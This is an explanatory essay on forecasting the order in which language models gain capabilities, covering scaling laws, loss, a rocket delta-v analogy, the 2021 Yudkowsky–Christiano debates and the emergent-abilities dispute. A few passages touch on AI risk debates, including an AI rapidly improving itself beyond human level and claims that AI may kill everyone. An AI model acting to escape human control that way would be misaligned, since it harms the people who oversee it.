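# Predicting the order in which language models gain capabilities

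## Scale, loss and what it means to predict an order

Language models learn to predict text. The strongest can also translate, write software and prove theorems, although nobody programmed those abilities individually. Developers can reliably get better predictions by training a larger model on more text, and they can forecast fairly well how much a given increase will lower the average error. They are much worse at forecasting which abilities will come with the lower error, and in what order. The order matters in practice, for example to a government that is counting on models being able to help defend computer networks before they can attack them.

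### Tokens, parameters, compute and loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. For the usual kind of model, this is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

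The error on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is zero if the model was certain and correct, 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The pretraining loss is the average of this error over a large body of text, measured in nats. (Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats. A loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of e^2.0, or about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

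Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, tokenized the same way. OpenAI, for example, measures its models on its own internal code. Pachocki (2026) published the company's series of values in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as part of a proposal that developers use them to set shared limits. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, lists about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, which are perplexities of roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Comparing those figures with a loss of 2.0 on general text would not show which model is better.

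### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Under a power law, each doubling cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5 percent when data was plentiful. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

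The formula that most later work uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted one equation to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. The constants E, A, B, a and b are fitted here rather than derived from theory, and their values are specific to one kind of model and one mixture of text.

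The published constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the errors to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. They re-estimated the constants from 240 of the original data points as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. To illustrate the sizes involved, we can apply the corrected formula to one imaginary model and two real ones, Gopher and Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues compared and which used about the same compute.

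| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| Chinchilla with four times the parameters and tokens | 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.050 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 6.8 |

Using sixteen times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by about 0.06 nats, and no amount of compute would bring the loss on this text below 1.82. Yet small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. Chinchilla's calculated advantage over Gopher is 0.03 nats, but Hoffmann and colleagues found it better across a large range of tasks, with a gain of more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. The formula contains only N, D and five constants, none of which refers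 to a task, so a forecaster could not use it alone to predict the 7-point gain on MMLU or which subjects would improve first.

The method predicts loss well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a similar curve, with compute as the only variable, to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any of its partial results, the company predicted the final loss with high accuracy. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that when the Hoffmann formula was used to predict the loss of high-compute runs from low-compute ones, its accuracy fell as the gap in compute widened.

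### Amodei's puzzle

In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether one could say at which loss a given ability would emerge. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had earlier worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He answered that this was "much less predictable" than the loss itself, a statistical average that was "sometimes predictable even to several significant figures", which he thought was rare outside physics. It was very hard, he said, to predict when a model would start to do arithmetic or learn to code, and the change was sometimes abrupt. He compared predicting the loss to forecasting the average weather, which is possible, and predicting a specific ability to forecasting the weather on one particular day, which mostly isn't.

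Suppose that one token in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to an addition problem, and that a model learns to add, raising the probability it gives those answers from 1 percent to 99 percent. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.6 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.000046 nats, less than a thousandth of the drop from the sixteenfold increase in compute above. A forecast of the average loss that is accurate to three decimal places would be equally accurate whether or not the model had learned to add.

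The comparison has another weakness. A day's weather is hard to forecast because small measurement errors grow quickly, and Amodei gave no reason to think that learning behaves like that. A given day's weather also happens only once, whereas developers can train many models and watch the same skill appear in each. Skills could quite possibly appear at erratic times but in a fairly regular order. Amodei gave a reason to expect some regularity, though he warned that it was hand-waving. He suggested that common patterns in text, such as nouns following verbs, account for much of what there is to learn, and that subtler correlations come later.

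Others have noticed the same contrast. A year before the interview, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific capabilities. OpenAI announced its success in predicting GPT-4's loss but conceded in the same report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more compute, but not which skills it acquires or in what order.

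When OpenAI released its loss values in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a post that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). As a criticism of forecasters in general, this seems a little unfair. The loss is measured on a private body of code, so outsiders had little chance to state a forecast in those terms. The criticism applies with more force to OpenAI, which says it has tracked the measure since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

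### Three different orders

Here, a capability is the ability to do a defined task at a defined success rate under stated test conditions. That success rate is the threshold, and the capability's onset is the first point at which a model passes it. The order of onsets can depend on the threshold. If models start to succeed at task A earlier than at task B but then improve faster at B, they may pass 50 percent on A first but 80 percent on B first.

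"The first point" can also refer to three different things, and people who argue about order often have different ones in mind.

The order in which language models gain capabilities can mean three things. The first is the order within a single training run. Liu and colleagues define it by the first training step at which a model's performance on a task exceeds the threshold, and they look for that step in copies of the model that its developers saved roughly every 20 billion tokens. The second is the order across models of increasing size. Researchers train a series of models by the same recipe, test each one when it is finished, and note the smallest that passes. The third is the order at the frontier, given by the dates on which the best models in existence first pass each threshold. Public debate is nearly always about this third order, while most controlled experiments concern the first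 two.

A half-trained large model is not equivalent to a fully trained small one, even when their losses are the same. By the corrected formula, a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one of 70 billion parameters trained on about 210 billion tokens both have a loss of 2.05 nats. The larger model has seen about a twentieth as much text, so one might guess that it knows fewer rare facts and is better at something else, but the formula doesn't predict such differences, and only tests can show whether they exist. Researchers have already made mistakes by treating losses from partway through a run as final losses. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, and attributed part of the earlier error to using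 losses from the middle of long runs. Those losses are higher than a run planned to end at that point would have reached, because developers reduce the size of the parameter adjustments towards the end of a run.

It is harder still to get from an order by model size to an order in calendar time, because successive frontier models also differ in their data, design and post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as rewarding it for correct solutions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. Because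 the loss hardly changed, the abilities that arrived in those years cannot be ordered by loss. The Rupture Brief cites Anthropic's figures for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which share a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

Even when loss determines the order in which capabilities appear, the time between them depends on how fast loss falls. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Two capabilities whose onsets lie 0.02 nats apart would arrive about eleven months apart on the old trend and about seven weeks apart on the new one. Both might then first appear in the same release, which would not show whether a forecast of their order was correct.

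### That, when, and before what

Forecasts about capabilities also differ in how much they specify. The weakest kind, which includes Pachocki's, predicts only that some new capability will appear. KIberblick reports that he expects further abilities that will change the field once OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but that he does not know which ones and suspects that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. A forecast of timing names the capability and gives the date, model size or loss at which it will appear. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) left open whether anyone could reliably make even this kind of forecast far in advance for specific capabilities.

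A sequencing forecast predicts which capability will come before which, or which scaling milestone (a stated level of compute, size or loss) will bring which capability. Predicting which of two capabilities comes first can be easier than predicting dates. Suppose a forecaster expects capability A in 2030 and capability B in 2031, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of three years on each date. If the errors are independent, the chance that A comes first is only about 59 percent. If they mostly share a cause, such as how fast compute budgets grow, and have a correlation of 0.95, the chance rises to about 85 percent, even though each date is as uncertain as before. Confidence in the order therefore depends heavily on whether the same factors hold back both capabilities.

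## What rocket physics fixes in advance and what it leaves open

In spaceflight, one quantity limits a whole series of milestones, and people could rank those milestones decades before they reached any of them. The quantity is delta-v, the total change in speed a rocket can achieve by burning its propellant. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the formula for it in 1903 and was the first to use it to ask whether rockets could go fast enough for space travel. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later.

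### An order derived from physics

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backwards. If it has mass m and throws out a small mass dm at a speed v relative to itself, the rest of the rocket speeds up by v × dm/m, because total momentum stays the same. A kilogram of propellant therefore adds more speed late in the burn, when there is less rocket left to push. Adding up these small gains gives the rocket equation:

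delta-v = exhaust velocity × ln(initial mass / final mass)

The initial mass includes the propellant and the final mass does not. With an exhaust velocity of 3.0 km/s, roughly what a kerosene engine achieves, and a mass ratio of 10, delta-v is 3.0 × 2.30, or 6.9 km/s. That is too little for low Earth orbit, which takes about 9.4 km/s. Orbital speed is about 7.8 km/s, and a rocket loses another 1.5 to 2 km/s on the way up, mostly to gravity. Shortt (2017) explains that the rocket has to climb steeply at first to get above most of the atmosphere, and the propellant it burns then adds little to its speed.

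Building a larger rocket of the same proportions doesn't help, because only the ratio of the masses counts. To reach 9.4 km/s in a single stage, this rocket would need a mass ratio of 23, so propellant would make up 96 percent of its mass at launch. According to the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, a real rocket bound for orbit is 85 to 90 percent propellant, which is a mass ratio between roughly 7 and 10.

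The usual solution is to build the rocket in stages and drop each one when it is empty. Suppose a rocket has a mass of 1,000 tonnes at launch and its first stage burns 800 tonnes of propellant. The mass ratio for that burn is 1,000/200, or 5, so the rocket gains 4.83 km/s. It then drops the empty first stage, say 80 tonnes, and lights the second with 120 tonnes left. Burning 96 of those tonnes gives another ratio of 5 and another 4.83 km/s. The total is 9.7 km/s, enough for orbit, with 24 tonnes left for the second stage's structure and the payload. A single stage burning the same amount of propellant would have gained only 6.8 km/s.

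Other destinations have their own requirements, which engineers can calculate from gravity and distance without building anything. The figures below are approximate and assume a launch from the ground.

| Milestone | Delta-v (km/s) | First without people | First with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 km and straight back down | 1.4, plus losses | 1944 | May 1961 |
| Low Earth orbit | 9.4 | 1957 | April 1961 |
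| Landing on the Moon | 15.3 | 1966 | July 1969 |
| Landing on the Moon and returning | 18.1 | 1970 | July 1969 |

The requirements do not depend on the spacecraft's mass, so the same ranking applies to every conventional rocket. The dates of the first uncrewed flights follow it exactly. The dates of the first crewed flights do not quite follow it, because Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth about three weeks before Alan Shepard made the first crewed suborbital flight. A rocket that can reach orbit can also make a suborbital flight, but the Soviet programme did not send a person on one first. The ranking covers what rockets can do, while the order of historical flights also depends on what people chose to attempt.

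### Milestones that delta-v does not rank

In December 2015, 46 years after the Moon landing, SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster, the first time anyone had landed the booster of an orbital rocket. The booster is the large first stage, which normally falls back to Earth as wreckage. A forecaster who ranked the two achievements by delta-v would have predicted the opposite order, because a returning booster only needs enough propellant to brake.

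The equation does determine how much speed the rocket gives up to land its first stage. If the first stage in the example above keeps back 30 tonnes of propellant, it can slow itself by about 0.96 km/s on the way down. The rocket then loses 0.42 km/s and falls just short of orbit, so its payload would have to shrink. Whether landing the booster is worth the smaller payload depends on what a new booster costs and how often the owner wants to fly. The Apollo programme was racing the Soviet Union and made few flights, so it could discard its boosters. A company that sells launches has more reason to reuse them. Landing a booster also took engineering that the equation leaves out, such as restarting engines in flight and steering a nearly empty stage onto a small pad.

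Even for destinations, a lower delta-v doesn't always mean an easier trip. Getting from low orbit to the surface of the Moon takes about 5.9 km/s, because the Moon has no air to brake against. Getting from low orbit onto a path to Mars takes about 4.3 km/s, and the Martian atmosphere can do most of the braking. A one-way trip to Mars therefore needs less delta-v, but it lasts more than eight months instead of a few days, and no human has made the trip.

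Money and purpose also affect when the milestones that delta-v ranks are reached. Yuri Kondratyuk, a Ukrainian engineer, proposed in 1919 the method that Apollo used fifty years later, in which the main ship waits in lunar orbit while a small lander goes down. Progress in between depended largely on governments deciding to pay for it. A reader commenting on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one of a series of 2021 debates published by Yudkowsky's research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for sudden jumps in the histories of many technologies. The reader placed the jump in spaceflight at the beginning of the space race, and noted that the German missile programme behind the V-2 cost about as much as the Manhattan Project.

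### Loss as the delta-v of language models

Like delta-v, pretraining loss is a single number that developers can predict from the resources they put in, and each further improvement takes a multiple of those resources. In the rocket example, every extra 3.0 km/s multiplies the mass ratio by 2.7. The returns shrink faster with language models. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, using sixteen times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by 0.061 nats, and a further factor of sixteen lowers it by only 0.037.

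Language models have no table of requirements that lists the loss at which a model will be able to translate Finnish, find a security flaw or prove a given theorem. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology made this point about an earlier generation of models. It argued that scaling laws describe only the fall in perplexity, whereas users care about new abilities, and that no law-like regularity governs how those emerge. The last claim may be too strong, since there could be a regularity that nobody had found.

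Researchers could test models and tabulate the loss at which each ability first appeared, but they couldn't derive that table in advance. An engineer can calculate orbital speed from the Earth's mass and radius, which don't depend on the rocket, but nobody has a comparable independent measure of how hard translation is for a language model. The table also might not apply to the next model. A spacecraft needs the same delta-v to reach the Moon whichever rocket carries it, whereas two language models with nearly the same loss, such as GPT-4o and o1, can differ widely in ability. The order in which language models gain abilities therefore looks more like the order of the Moon landing and the booster landing than like the list of destinations.

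Writers on AI have mostly used rocket analogies to discuss alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, rather than the order in which capabilities appear. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) illustrates alignment with people who have learned to build rockets by trial and error without discovering Newton's laws. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, another essay about MIRI's work, compares alignment to getting a Moon mission to the correct destination.

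A remark Yudkowsky made in the 2021 debates comes closer. He pictured his opponents at the dawn of humanity, comparing how high different species fly to calculate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere, though no such data would have helped them predict rockets.

### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's opponents in those debates expected AI to develop more gradually than he did. They included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy.

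Yudkowsky held that we can use general arguments to establish where a process will end without establishing how it will get there. He and Nate Soares illustrated this in a 2025 book with a melting ice cube. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they write that nobody can calculate the exact path by which the ice melts, but "we know where almost all paths lead". Quirk quibbles that the analogy implies the confidence of a natural law, which is probably more than Yudkowsky and Soares have. Yudkowsky had conceded something similar in 2021, when he said he would speak quite differently if his claims about AI were a matter of thermodynamics.

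He thought the history of technology was a poor guide to the path. His example was the Wright Flyer, which made the first powered and controlled flights in 1903. He argued that nobody could have foreseen it by studying trends in travel or asking which industries used its forerunners, because the earlier machines didn't fly. Historians can fit it into a story about transport afterwards, but such a story would have done little to help people at the time forecast it. He allowed that trends predict well in the narrow case where a quantity follows a steady graph, forecasters firmly know what a threshold on the graph corresponds to, and the threshold is not too far beyond the existing data.

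An engineer forecasting orbital flight from the delta-v of successive rockets could meet all of those conditions. Someone forecasting a language model's abilities from its loss has the steady graph but doesn't know what the thresholds correspond to, so they cannot tell how far away the thresholds are.

The Flyer arguably falls under the exception too. The Wright brothers had measured the lift of model wings in a wind tunnel, and they worked out how much power their aircraft would need before they had an engine for it. Anyone with those figures could have followed engines as they became lighter and judged roughly when flight would be possible, although no trend in travel would have shown it. Similarly, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, abruptly shortened the fastest crossing, because aircraft were already much faster than ships by the time they had the range. But the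 width of the ocean was known, so a forecaster who followed the range of aircraft could have predicted the jump. In the comments on *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, one reader rejected the comparison between language models and early flight because people's knowledge of the two is not similar, which seems right at least for thresholds.

Cotra, describing what she took to be Christiano's view, read the same history differently. A new technology does first appear on a particular day, but as a poor prototype, and it has large effects on the world only after years of investment. On this reading, the Flyer corresponds to something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of AI, and the period since AlexNet corresponds to the later growth of aviation. The quantities that should improve steadily are those that many people work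 hard to improve, such as the cost of travel per mile, and height flown was not one of them in 1903.

This view does predict an order, in which a weak version of an ability comes before a strong one and large economic effects come later still. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to improve itself to far beyond human level in two years would come before one able to do so in two hours, but he disputed that the interval between them would be long. Participants in the later discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* disagree about much the same thing. One argues that most of the work on a more brain-like kind of AI will be in making it relevant at all, and another replies that developers would find uses for an early, weaker version.

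However, the rule does not rank different abilities. Christiano and Yudkowsky had put rough probabilities on whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before it greatly accelerated economic growth. Christiano said it was not at all clear to him where formal mathematics lay among the useful things AI could do, and guessed that it was somewhere in the middle. The trends he relied on could not settle the question, as a table of requirements would have.

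In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to the idea that first versions are generally weak, arguing that how weak they are depends on the technology. To anticipate a year in which explosives become able to destroy cities, he said, one should study the relevant physics, and the history of the steam engine would add little. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that nuclear weapons rested on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump, and that he saw nothing comparable in AI. The reader who went through the histories of technology had put the rate of large jumps at about 24 percent, and Shah thought it might be as low as 5 percent for AI. Neither figure helps much in predicting the order in which capabilities appear, since a jump can occur in any of them.

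### Whether a deep theory must predict in advance

In one of the 2021 conversations, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about which capabilities would come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Yudkowsky could not think of any. He said that under his model of the future this was "not particularly something I am supposed to know", except in the rare cases where it is predictable.

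Ngo had earlier pressed Yudkowsky on expected utility, the abstraction behind much of his thinking. Yudkowsky claimed that a mind trained until it solves many new problems will tend to weigh possible outcomes by how much it wants them and how probable they are, and to divide its resources among plans accordingly. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He said that people easily overestimate how strongly existing data support an elegant theory, and that making falsifiable predictions is close to the only reliable safeguard. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in places where nobody had thought to apply it, and gave the many applications of the central limit theorem as an example.

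Yudkowsky replied that his theory's predictions are so basic that people mistake them for common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that humans will enjoy sex, but this impresses nobody because everybody already knew it. He thought the Apollo programme was good evidence for the abstraction, because evolution had shaped humans to run around the savanna and they also went to the Moon. He argued that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general problem-solving available, so anyone who declines to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo countered that, with only two examples, it was a major omission that nobody had used the theory to make successful predictions about either.

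Rocketry gives some support to both sides of this dispute. Newton's mechanics did not imply when people would land on the Moon, or that they would do so before anyone landed a booster, and nobody considers that a flaw in the theory. Yudkowsky is therefore right that a sound theory need not predict every step. But engineers had good reason to apply Newton's mechanics to rockets that nobody had built, because it had already passed hard tests elsewhere, such as predicting the return of Halley's comet in 1758. Yudkowsky offered no comparable success for expected utility. Even if he is right about where AI development ends, by his own account his model gives little information about which capabilities will come first.

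Yudkowsky did give some weight to advance predictions by others. Ngo asked whether GPT-3's abilities were evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that they were some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which seemed to him close to Christiano's. His reason was that Amodei appeared to have made something like a prediction of them beforehand. He did not think this was enough to show that a much larger model of the same design would match humans.

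## How smooth improvement becomes sudden success on a task

Many tests for language models give credit only for a completely correct answer. A sum with one wrong digit gets no credit, and a program with one wrong character may not run. On such a test, a model can improve for a long time while its score stays near zero, then reach a passing score within one or two increases in size. Much of this follows from simple arithmetic, which also shows how the order in which two capabilities appear can depend on the threshold.

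### From tokens to whole answers

Suppose an answer is n tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole answer right is p^n. When n is large, p^n stays close to zero until p is close to 1. On a 30-token answer, a model that gets 80 percent of tokens right produces a fully correct answer about once in 800 attempts. At 90 percent it succeeds about once in 24 attempts, at 95 percent about once in five, and at 99 percent about three times in four.

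A small test makes the rise look even sharper. If a model's true success rate is one in 800 and the test has 200 questions, the model will most likely score zero, the same as a model that cannot do the task at all.

The table applies the formula to two imaginary tasks at five model sizes. Answers are 3 tokens long for task A and 30 for task B.

| Model size | A, per token | A, whole answer | B, per token | B, whole answer |
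|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.90 | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 21.6% | 0.95 | 21.5% |
| 3 | 0.70 | 34.3% | 0.98 | 54.5% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 42.2% | 0.985 | 63.5% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 51.2% | 0.99 | 74.0% |

The order in which the same models succeed at tasks A and B depends on the threshold for success. With a threshold of 10 percent, they succeed at A first, at size 1, and at B at size 2. With a threshold of 50 percent, they succeed at B first, at size 3, and at A at size 5.

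The order of the two tasks reverses because the answer loss on B starts higher than the loss on A but falls by a larger percentage. A difference in answer length alone would not cause the reversal. The loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, or n × (−ln p), and the chance of a correct answer is e to the power of minus that sum. A 10 percent success rate therefore corresponds to an answer loss of 2.30 nats and a 50 percent rate to 0.69 nats, however long the answer is. To get from 10 to 50 percent on any task, a model has to cut its answer loss by a factor of 3.3. If both losses fell by the same percentage with each increase in size, the task that reached one threshold first would reach all of them first. In the example, the loss on A falls from 2.08 to 0.67 nats, about a third of its starting value, while the loss on B falls from 3.16 to 0.30, about a tenth.

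Some tokens are harder than others, which can make the formula inaccurate. If a model is certain to get 29 tokens right and has a 20 percent chance on the remaining one, its average accuracy per token is 97.3 percent. Raising that average to the thirtieth power gives 44 percent, but the model produces a correct answer only 20 percent of the time.

### The tasks that jumped

The best-known collection of sudden improvements is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On their graphs, performance stays near the level of random guessing until the models reach a critical scale, then rises well above it.

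One example is a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design or training objective might explain the failure. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later scored above chance without such a change in design.

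Wei and colleagues also tabulated the scale at which each ability appeared, which gives a coarse order of onset by model size. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but only the 175-billion-parameter model could add four- and five-digit numbers, beat chance on MMLU, and do a task about directions in a grid. There was no GPT-3 model between those two sizes, so the table cannot show which of these three abilities came first. The same ability can also appear at different sizes in different model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

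They then sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their performance curves. Performance rose smoothly on 58 tasks, jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25, and jumped only with PaLM on 42. No model beat chance on another 45. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because they had too few questions. A forecaster would have struggled to guess a task's group from its subject. Arithmetic and mathematics tasks had a relatively low share of jumps, although some of the earliest reported jumps were in arithmetic. Reasoning tasks were not especially likely to jump. Performance jumped with the earlier models on a task that pairs Swahili with English proverbs, but only with PaLM on a task about English proverbs alone.

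Wei and colleagues knew that scoring might be responsible, so they took six tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and measured the loss on the correct answers. On all six, the loss improved even among the small models whose scores were no better than chance, which means those models were getting better at the tasks without scoring higher. But the researchers found nothing in the loss that predicted where the jump would come. On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the point of the jump, so the underlying improvement was not perfectly steady.

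### Jumps that come from the metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps result from researchers' choice of metric. It starts from the p^n formula and assumes that the loss per token falls as a power law with model size. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which the paper acknowledges is not really true, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

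The researchers tested this on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they scored answers by exact match, accuracy jumped suddenly as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. If a model gets each of an answer's n tokens right with probability p, this distance is about n × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises, and the measured improvement was gradual. When they added enough test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^n, the probability of getting every token right.

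Outsiders could not test most of the models with published jumps, so for these the researchers analyzed the published BIG-bench results. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92 percent of the jumps that Jason Wei had listed by hand. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, such as a gender-bias score, suit only a few tasks and so had few chances to show a jump. In a stronger test, the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps deliberately, using small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a cut-off, the networks appeared to gain an ability suddenly.

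Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Schaeffer and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, where they wrote that the reported emergent abilities were probably artefacts of the analysis and that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, but they do conflict over partial credit. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with metrics that reward partly correct text, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues would reply that such metrics can also change abruptly. They showed by simulation that a small rise in the error rate per token can cause a steep fall in one such metric, which measures overlap with reference texts. That is a fair reply for that metric, but it doesn't explain the elbow in the loss.

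The word "mirage" also understates what a jump means to a user. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one that is 95 percent correct. For that person, exact match is the right metric, and the sudden rise in usefulness is real even if nothing sudden happened inside the model. Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible metric for word unscrambling. The 2023 paper did establish that a flat score is poor evidence that a model is making no progress.

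### Wrong answers count too

The p^n formula does not cover multiple-choice tests, where the answer is often a single choice and scores still jump. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how these scores are calculated. The evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed choices and counts the question as correct if the right choice has the highest probability.

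A forecaster who predicts exactly how much probability a model will give the correct answer to a multiple-choice question may still not know whether the model will score 1 or 0. Suppose the question has four choices and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong choice gets 0.2 and the model scores 1, because the correct choice has the highest probability. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong choice, it scores 0.

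The researchers measured how much each step reduces predictability, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct choice. When they divided the probability of the correct choice by the total probability of the listed choices, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each question as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

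Part of the reason is that larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong choices as well as the right one, perhaps because all of them are plausible English. Wei and colleagues had seen the same thing in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together, then separated at the scale where accuracy jumped. The loss on the correct answers had been improving all along, but it did not show when the two log-probabilities would separate. Averaging over many questions does not solve this, because a shift of probability from one wrong choice to another can change the score on one question without an opposite change on another to cancel it.

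*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the point to text that a model writes itself. It proposes measuring how often the correct token ranks among the model's top predictions, because loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. A model that always outputs its most probable token will be right if the correct token has a probability of 0.3 and every alternative has less, but wrong if the correct token has 0.45 and another has 0.5. The new measure improved predictably with model size over five orders of magnitude, which suggests that forecasters could use it alongside loss.

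### What later work kept

Later researchers have largely accepted that exact-match scoring and small test sets can make gradual progress look sudden, but not that this explains every jump. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the 2023 paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats abrupt improvements on particular tasks as real and hard to predict from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents emergent abilities as established but their suddenness as contested.

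Later work by members of the same team has undercut one claim from 2023. In the first paper, switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's progress look smooth. In the 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues found that progress can look smooth and still be hard to predict, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answer choices and so did not restore the lost correlation with compute.

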